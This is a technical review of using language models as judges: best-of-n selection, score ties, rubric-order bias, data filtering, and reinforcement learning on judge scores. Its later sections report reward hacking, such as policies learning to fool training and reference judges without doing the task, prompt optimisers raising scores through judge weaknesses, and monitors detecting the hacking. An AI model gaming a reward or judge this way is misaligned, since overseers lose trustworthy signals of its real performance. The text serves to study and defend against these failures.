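A judge's scores may match the reference scores on the average quality of answers to each prompt. For example, both may be generally high for answers to an easy factual question and generally low for answers to a hard proof. This agreement raises the correlation between the two sets of scores, but it doesn't help the judge pick the best answer, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same average.

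Suppose four answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93, and four answers to a hard question have 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30. A judge that gives 95 to every answer to the easy question and 40 to every answer to the hard one has a correlation of 0.98 with the reference scores, but it can't choose between answers to the same question.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.47 to 0.27. This within-prompt correlation, r, is the better guide to selection. If scores were normally distributed and never tied, an answer that the judge scored one standard deviation above the prompt's average would be, on average, r standard deviations above it in real quality.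 Recovery, the fraction of the possible gain captured by choosing the top-scoring answer, would therefore equal r.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
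| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stayed within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for all five, so the simple rule works fairly well. The paper's table of thresholds fits less well. It lists 0.17 as the correlation needed for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 recovered only 21% with a correlation of 0.27. GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much as GPT-5, so 21% is not the limit for LLM judges.

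How well a judge picks the best answer depends as much on the candidates as on the judge. When Landesberg included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the four reasonable answers apart. Choosing among several answers from one model is harder, because those answers tend to be similar. In a test where GPT-4.1-mini judged four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, but the test used only 24 prompts, so the true figure could be quite different.

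Selection can still help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that letting a judge pick among several answers improved responses to medical and scientific questions. Their evaluation also relied on an LLM grader, so part of the measured improvement could reflect preferences that the two models share. Even at 21% recovery, the chosen answers are better on average than random ones, but that improvement has to justify the extra computation of generating and judging n answers instead of one.

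### Ties, and whether direct comparison helps

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, so nearly every selection was partly random. Some ties were justified, since the reference scores also tied on 16% of pairs. Two Qwen3 judges had the same problem in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where they gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10.

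Breaking the ties does not necessarily improve the choice. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Zhang, Li and colleagues got fewer ties by asking for a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion instead of a true-or-false judgment, but the ratings weren't consistently more accurate.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped more, at least with pairs. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs and compared its direct verdicts with the choices implied by its separate scores:

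| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The judge could often tell apart answers that it had scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score when rating them separately, but the reference preferred one. When the judge compared the answers directly, it picked one in almost all of these pairs, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

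The 61.2% still overstates how well pairwise judging would choose among four answers. Choosing from two is easier, and 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, a choice GPT-5 almost always got right. The two rows of the table can be compared with each other because they use the same pairs, but neither is comparable with the 21.0% for best-of-4.

Errors also accumulate when a system has to make several comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses an economical method: shuffle the answers, compare the first two, and match the winner against the next until none are left. This takes n − 1 comparisons. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, roughly GPT-5's rate on the matched pairs. With four candidates, the best answer has to win three comparisons in a row if it starts in the first pair, two if it comes third, and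 one if it comes last. Averaged over the four positions, its chance of surviving is

(0.8³ + 0.8³ + 0.8² + 0.8) / 4 = 0.62.

An 80% success rate on pairs thus becomes 62% on sets of four.

Landesberg's tests of pairwise judging with four candidates gave conflicting results. On 3,741 prompts, combining pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six possible pairs. In a stricter test that compared all six, switching from separate scores to pairwise judging lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. It also at least doubled the number of tokens the judges used (the word fragments by which providers charge). These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main set that recovery levels clearly don't carry over from one set to the other.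 A developer who wants to use pairwise judging for best-of-n needs to test it with the intended number of candidates.

### Reordering a rubric's options

A judge's choice can also change with details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the answers. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied prompts that show the judge a single answer and a list describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. They changed only the order of the list, which might begin with score 3, for example, or run from 5 down to 1. Across their ten orders, each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that responded only to the text would choose each position 20% of the time.

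Several judges favored scores listed in certain positions. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose whichever score came last 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose the first 27.8% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased of the six judges, with rates close to the 20% expected without bias.

The researchers then checked whether the order affected which of four answers ranked first. They ranked the answers by average score across the ten orders, and again by average score across ten runs in the usual order, 1 to 5. For GPT-OSS-120B, the top answer differed between the two rankings on 21% of MT-Bench prompts, 36% of prompts from Vicuna-Bench (a similar set of chatbot questions) and 38% of SummEval items. Across all six judges, the figures ranged from 15% to 41%.

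The paper attributes these changes to the order of the options alone, but ties probably account for many of them. The judges ran at a setting that gives nearly the same output every time, so ten runs in one order mostly repeat the same whole number, while averaging over ten different orders produces fractions. Suppose the usual order gives four answers scores of 4, 4, 3 and 4, and the ten-order averages are 4.1, 4.3, 3.2 and 3.9. If the software breaks ties in favour of the first answer, the winner changes from the first to the second, although the usual order scored them equally. The paper doesn't say how it broke ties.

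The pattern across judges also suggests that ties or noise caused many of the changes. Gemma 3 27B had by far the strongest preference for a position, yet its top answer changed less often than GPT-OSS-120B's on all three datasets. The 21% to 38% range is therefore better evidence that the top answer changes easily than that the rubric's order caused each change.

In either case, the remedy takes only a few extra runs. Averaging over all ten orders improved agreement with human ratings. Three different orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%, but repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, their order needs shuffling too, because moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

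### A weak signal wastes the selection, a bias steers it

Recovery can be low because a judge's scores are noisy or because the judge favors something other than quality, and the recovery figure does not distinguish between these causes. Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in quality and elaboration, which are unrelated and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. One judge's score is quality plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Another judge's score is quality plus elaboration. Both scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.71 with quality, so both judges recover 71% of the possible gain.

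The noisy judge's picks are no more elaborate than the average answer, while the biased judge's picks are 0.73 standard deviations more elaborate with four candidates and 1.25 with sixteen. Extra candidates improve the noisy judge's selection, though less than they should. In this simple case they also improve the biased judge's selection, but they make its picks more elaborate too.

An evaluator can distinguish bias from a weak signal by comparing the selected answers with the whole pool on length, formatting and other features, and ideally also with the answers human readers select from that pool. Landesberg found that length did not systematically bias GPT-5's errors, which suggests that most of the lost gain in that case came from a weak signal. That check did not cover formatting, for which Soumik found much stronger preferences in other judges.

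Adding candidates can also make the judge more likely to choose a rare kind of answer that it overrates, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes for flawed reward models. If 1 answer in 100 contains something that the judge greatly overrates, a set of four includes such an answer about 4% of the time and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that, on tests with right or wrong answers, the accuracy of some existing reward models levelled off or fell as the number of candidates grew. The paper's own models kept improving, so this isn't inevitable, although researchers have an interest in showing that their new method does better.

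Whether a bias does harm depends on how often the favoured feature accompanies a good answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that they tended to prefer whichever answer looked more informative. In the original benchmark, the more informative-looking answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The same judge can therefore pass a test on one pool of answers and fail on another.

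### What a filter keeps

Filtering by a judge can improve training data. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples selected by DeepSeek-V3 and on randomly selected ones, and the judge's selection generally gave better results. Judges can also remove obvious defects. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs about two books on a scale of 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as badly formed, and cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. *DKL* used this to clean test data, but the procedure is the same for training data.

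Such a filter applies one pass mark to the whole pool instead of picking the best answer to each prompt. In Landesberg's data, about three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts, so a single pass mark would mostly have removed whole prompts, probably the harder ones, and done much less to separate good answers from bad. The model would then train on fewer examples of the tasks it most needs to practice.

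A filter can select for style openly. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal models, used a judge to score examples on several qualities, including fluency and a consistent legal style, and discarded any example with a score below 7. That may be sensible for legal writing, where style is part of the purpose. A preference that nobody chose is a greater risk. If a developer had a markdown and a plain version of each answer and kept the one the judge preferred, most of Soumik's judges would keep far more markdown than his two human readers would have.

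That example applies a pairwise preference to an invented pool, and direct measurements of how an LLM judge's filtering changes the style of real training data are scarce. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of automatic filter. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that keep the worked solutions to which a language model assigns the highest probability. The selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400, so the filter unintentionally made the data much shorter. Yet longer solutions scored higher when length was examined on its own. The filter was favouring solutions with longer individual steps, which happened to be shorter overall. Comparing the data before and after filtering shows that it has changed, but finding the cause takes a controlled test.

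Developers sometimes check what their filter keeps. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used a judge to select 2,871 of 4,413 records of AI agents at work. A second judge agreed with the first on 91 of 100 sampled records, and the kept data still covered subjects from software engineering to business operations. Neither check would reveal a shift in style, because two judges that favor the same style will agree, and a dataset can keep its mix of subjects while its answers become longer.

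### Improving prompts with a judge

Unlike best-of-n, automatic prompt improvement can compare two versions of a prompt over many test cases, which averages out some of the judge's noise. But the test sets are often small, and the program tries many versions. With 50 cases, a version no better than the old one wins at least 30 of them about 10% of the time. If the program tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one wins 30 or more cases is almost 90%. Retesting the winners on a second set of cases that the program didn't use for choosing will identify most of these false improvements.

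Checking on a second set doesn't remove a judge's bias, because the same judge grades that set too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without checking correctness. Best-of-n selection would keep the wordier answers, while a program that revises prompts could add an instruction to elaborate, which would lengthen every later answer. The instruction is in plain language, so a person can read it and remove it, though its effect on the answers may be hard to predict from the wording.

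Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes several months of running such programs for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. The programs repeatedly raised the score without doing the task better, by exploiting weaknesses in the judge, the test software or the reference labels. Wahi recommends making fixed, mechanical checks able to overrule the judge. The report is one developer's account, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen in real use but not how often. Repeated revision against the same judge also begins to resemble training, which optimizes against the judge much more strongly.

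The judge must also see any constraints and source material that the answer has to follow. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system revised its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge could not see either the relevant constraints or the source material, the revised answers scored worse than the originals on tests of instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, they got worse with every round, and showing the judge the user's request without the constraints didn't prevent the loss. What the judge saw mattered more than which of the study's three judges was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

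## Training a model on a judge's scores

Best-of-n selection applies a judge's preferences once and leaves the model unchanged. In training, the judge's scores change the model, and the changed model writes the next answers for the judge to score. Over thousands of rounds, a small preference in the judge can therefore become a regular pattern in the model's answers. Experiments from 2026 repeatedly produced this effect, although most used small models and one used a large bias that the researchers had added themselves.

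### How a score changes the model

The main experiments all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. One round has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, typically eight or 16.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training software converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the rest of its group.
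4. The software adjusts the policy, making every token of an answer with a positive advantage slightly more likely and every token of an answer with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

The advantage of answer i, whose score is rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Suppose four answers are equally good and each deserves 0.60 out of 1, but two contain a phrase that the judge slightly favours, so they score 0.65. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.025. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two answers with the phrase an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give ±0.87.) The judge's slight preference therefore determines the whole update. A preference of 0.005 would have had the same effect, because the division removes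 the size of the gap.

The phrase matters much less when the answers differ in quality. In the table's second group, two answers deserve 0.80 and two deserve 0.40, and the phrase again adds 0.05.

| Answer | Score, equal quality | Advantage | Score, unequal quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with the phrase | 0.65 | +1.00 | 0.85 | +1.12 |
| 2, with the phrase | 0.65 | +1.00 | 0.45 | −0.87 |
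| 3, without it | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.80 | +0.87 |
| 4, without it | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 |

The answers with the phrase now have an average advantage of only +0.12. This update mostly rewards quality, though it still makes the phrase a little more likely. As training goes on and more of the answers in each group are about equally good, the phrase will probably have more influence on the updates.

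GRPO magnifies random noise in the scores too, but the noise largely cancels out over many groups, while the effect of a bias accumulates. If each step raised the odds of the phrase by 5% (an invented figure), it would go from appearing in 1% of answers to appearing in half of them after about 94 steps.

The same arithmetic makes some biases harmless. Subtracting the group's mean score removes any bonus that every answer receives, such as the bonus from a judge that is equally lenient with all answers. A fixed bonus for answers from the judge's own model family also cancels out, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy. But a judge that prefers the answers most typical of its own style will still push the policy towards that style.

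Subtracting each prompt's mean score also removes differences between prompts. A judge's within-prompt correlation is therefore the better guide to what a policy can learn from the judge's scores, as it is for best-of-n selection.

### From reward models to rubrics

Length bias was a problem before developers used LLM judges as rewards. If the longer answer tends to win in the preference data, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a policy can easily raise its reward by writing more. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) cites several earlier studies for the claim that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

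Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that training on an imperfect reward first improves true quality and then reduces it, while the reward keeps rising. This pattern is now called overoptimisation. A plausible reason is that real improvements are among the easiest ways to raise the score at first. Once the policy has made them, most further increases in the score come from features that the reward model overrates.

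*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues also found less overoptimisation with larger reward models. Policy size made little difference, but they compared only two sizes and noted that other internal results conflicted with this finding.

Rubrics are partly a response to this problem. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write between seven and 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. They then turned the judge's yes-or-no verdicts into a reward:

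reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that met two essential criteria and an optional one but missed an important one would earn 2.3 / 3.0, or 0.77. In a second version, the judge saw all the criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

The second version worked better overall. Compared with training on a score given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could reflect its preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because style has little effect on a multiple-choice score.

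Rubric quality also mattered. In a separate HealthBench test, rubrics written with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one.

Some developers use the model they are training to judge its own answers. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2. Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a judge, using public and in-house preference data. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another instance of K2 compared pairs of answers using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance.

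A rubric can introduce its own bias. If it penalizes hedging, for example, the policy will learn to sound certain even where the evidence is mixed. Using the same model as both policy and judge adds another risk, because the judge may share the policy's habits and fail to penalize them as they grow.

### Adding one known bias

In ordinary training, researchers don't know a judge's exact biases, so they can't easily tell whether a rising score means better answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by adding a known bias to the judge. In its test environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge only checks whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy receives

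reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately. They call the rubric score "clean" because it excludes the bonus, but the judge that assigns it, Qwen3.5-27B, may have biases of its own. When two of the researchers graded samples from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095.

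The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On each dataset they tried four features: particular words, a fixed layout, a warm closing phrase, and praise for the answer within the answer. This made eight settings, each with one added bias.

Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated its onset to the first step at which the total reward exceeded the clean score by a set amount and the feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

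| Training data | Favoured feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

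The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. The last column gives HealthBench scores, except for the VerInstruct runs, which were scored on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark.

Training without the added bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three biased VerInstruct runs left the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the word and closing biases removed most of the improvement, and self-praise left the score almost seven points lower than before training.

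A developer who relied on a general benchmark could have missed this damage. The VerInstruct model trained with a self-praise bonus had dropped eight points on IFBench, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers. The untrained model scored 10.3 on Arena-Hard, and the model trained without the added bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored answers with some of the same habits.

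Arena-Hard may also be too imprecise to show the difference. With 500 questions and scores near 10%, sampling error alone is about 1.3 points per model. Either way, a stable Arena-Hard score was poor evidence that training had gone well. WritingBench, a test of writing quality, showed some harm outside the trained task. Self-praise training on HealthBench lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 3.3, while training without the bias lowered it to 4.1.

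### Why some biases take longer to find

No hacking appeared when the bonus was for warm closings on VerInstruct or a fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers think the policy rarely produced these features and so had few chances to be rewarded for them. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the sampled answers. With groups of eight, a feature found in 0.1% of answers appears in 0.8% of groups, while one found in 5% of answers appears in 34%. When a rare feature does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. If one of eight otherwise equally good answers has it, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

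For the six runs that did show hacking, the researchers explained the onset with an odds ratio. They took answers from the first 60 steps and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. The ratio is then

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among the rest).

Suppose self-praise appears in 10 of 100 successful answers and 20 of 100 unsuccessful ones. The odds are 10/90 and 20/80, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A policy learning to write better answers would then tend to drop self-praise along with other features of bad answers, which would delay its discovery of the bonus. A feature with an odds ratio above 1 would spread along with good answers before the bonus had much effect.

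The six runs fit this account fairly well. Self-praise had the lowest ratios on both datasets and the latest onsets. But even the highest ratio was only 1.09, so the features the policy found early were not strongly associated with success. The results are better evidence that an association with bad answers delays hacking than that an association with good answers speeds it up.

The evidence is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and reported that a lower odds ratio still went with a later onset, but their figures show the reverse for both bonuses. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench word bias had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the VerInstruct layout bias had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. How often the policy produces a feature, and differences between the two datasets, may matter as much as the odds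 ratio.

How fast a feature spread after onset depended partly on how easily the policy could produce it. In every run that showed hacking, except with the layout bias on VerInstruct, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time.

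The bonus of 0.5 was half of the rubric scale, which limits what the experiment can show about real judges. In the earlier group with answers of unequal quality, a bonus that large would give the answers with the phrase an average advantage of +0.78 instead of +0.12, and a poor answer with the phrase would outscore a good one without it. Reducing the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the HealthBench word bias from step 70 to step 133. A bonus of 0.05 might take much longer to have a visible effect, or have none before training ends, but the researchers did not test one that small.

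They also tested whether an observer could spot the hacking without seeing the separate scores. An AI agent that could compare answers from any stage of training and run its own analyses found all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at 16 training steps one at a time missed three of the six, even when it could see the rewards. A friendly closing looks normal in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every later answer has one.

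### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied judges with naturally occurring weaknesses. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model's judgments as the reference. Their reference model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9.

The researchers used about 164,000 of the reference judge's scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give a score immediately, and others learned to reason first, initially by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

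To avoid ties, they set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 10%, the reward is 7.10. If the probabilities are 88% and 12%, it is 7.12. This provides a usable signal where whole-number scores would tie. But such a small difference may reflect wording rather than quality, and GRPO scales it up when the other scores in the group are equally close.

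Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended up hacking that judge. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. Penalizing the policy for moving too far from the original model did not prevent it either, nor did giving the training judge rubrics written by the reference judge.

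The policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters got far higher scores from the reference judge. Their scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that a policy had learned to write text that did not do the task but led the judge to give it a high score. The policy did this consistently across the 100 examples they checked. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

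The approach also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the section of hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained on a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after the benchmark's correction for style, close to OpenAI's o3. Policies based on Qwen models did not reach this level, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

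Only judges that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning at length led to such high reference scores. Reasoning judges trained without this imitation led to the usual hacking, where policies scored high with the training judge and low with the reference judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But the policies with high reference scores got them by fooling the reference judge. It seems at least as likely that a judge that closely imitates the reference also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool the other.

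Agreement with the reference, the usual check on a judge, did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, on which 100 is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored slightly lower, at 85.9, yet the policies trained on it received much higher reference scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of how a judge will score the unusual answers a policy may find after hundreds of steps. The result also weakens any overoptimisation study that uses an LLM to measure true quality, because if the policy fools that model too, the study will not detect the expected fall in quality.

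### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

Better judges slowed the hacking in the runs without reasoning. This may have been because they were good at judging, or because they were more capable than the policy being trained on their scores. If only the gap in capability matters, a developer can't keep the same judge while training stronger models, because each stronger policy will need a stronger judge.

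Wang tried to separate the two explanations using school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final number. He trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of eight judges, in 12 combinations. He gave each judge a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution was right. He based the reward on how strongly the judge's output favoured "yes".

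The weakness here is a lack of skill rather than a bias toward some style. In one example, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. In a combination where Wang checked length, the wrong answers the judge accepted were about as long as those it rejected.

These results are for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of 200 test problems before this training. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

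| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
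| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the depth of the hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Late in training, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong answers, depending on the judge.

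Training on a judge's scores never raised the average share of problems solved by more than 4 percentage points, even with the best judge, so quality didn't show the clear early rise that Gao and colleagues described. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not explain its lack of progress.

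For the speed of hacking, Wang compared pairs of combinations chosen in advance. He measured the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Both pairs of combinations chosen in advance went against the explanation that a wide gap protects the judge. In one pair, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, compared with 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Despite the wider gap, the smaller policy fooled its judge after about 26 steps, while the larger policy took 90.

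These comparisons suggest that the judge's own skill matters more, but they aren't conclusive. The gap formula includes the judge's AUC, so the two explanations make similar predictions, and 12 combinations are too few to distinguish them statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as its policy did, so Wang could not properly test a judge weaker than the policy. He cites *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who studied weaker judges and found that weakening the judge sped up the hacking.

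The study also covers only one kind of task and very small policies, and its judges answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under the direction of Wang, the sole author, who says he checked the results.

Wang's finding that skill protects a judge seems to conflict with the results from Liu and colleagues, whose judges agreed closely with the reference but still failed. How the judges were trained may explain part of the difference. Wang used ordinary chat models, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges. Wang also cites Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who found that accurate mathematics graders could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning.

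The length of training also differed. Wang measured the depth of hacking between steps 101 and 150, and at least one of his judges was fooled increasingly often after that. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and their most successful policies took at least 700 to find a strategy that worked. A judge that resists hacking for 150 steps may still fail in a longer run.

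## What a trained model carries over to other tasks

A trained model is given far more kinds of prompt in use than the judge scored in training. A habit the judge rewarded would do limited harm if it appeared only on the training prompts. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the effects of a judge's mistakes about single answers mostly don't spread beyond those prompts, but that the effects of a preference about the form of an answer, or about a whole kind of question, can spread widely.

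### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-known case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at first. With GPT-5.4, mentions of these creatures became much more common, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science.

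Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The Nerdy prompt explains some of this difference, since it asked for playfulness.

To check whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers its models wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If the words had no effect on the reward, that figure would be about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how large the difference in scores was, but even a slight difference may be enough to affect training, because methods such as GRPO scale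 up small gaps between scores.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet creature words also became more common in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion as in Nerdy samples. For example, if the share of Nerdy samples containing "goblin" tripled from 2% to 6%, the share of other samples containing it might also triple, from 0.02% to 0.06%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to samples without the prompt.

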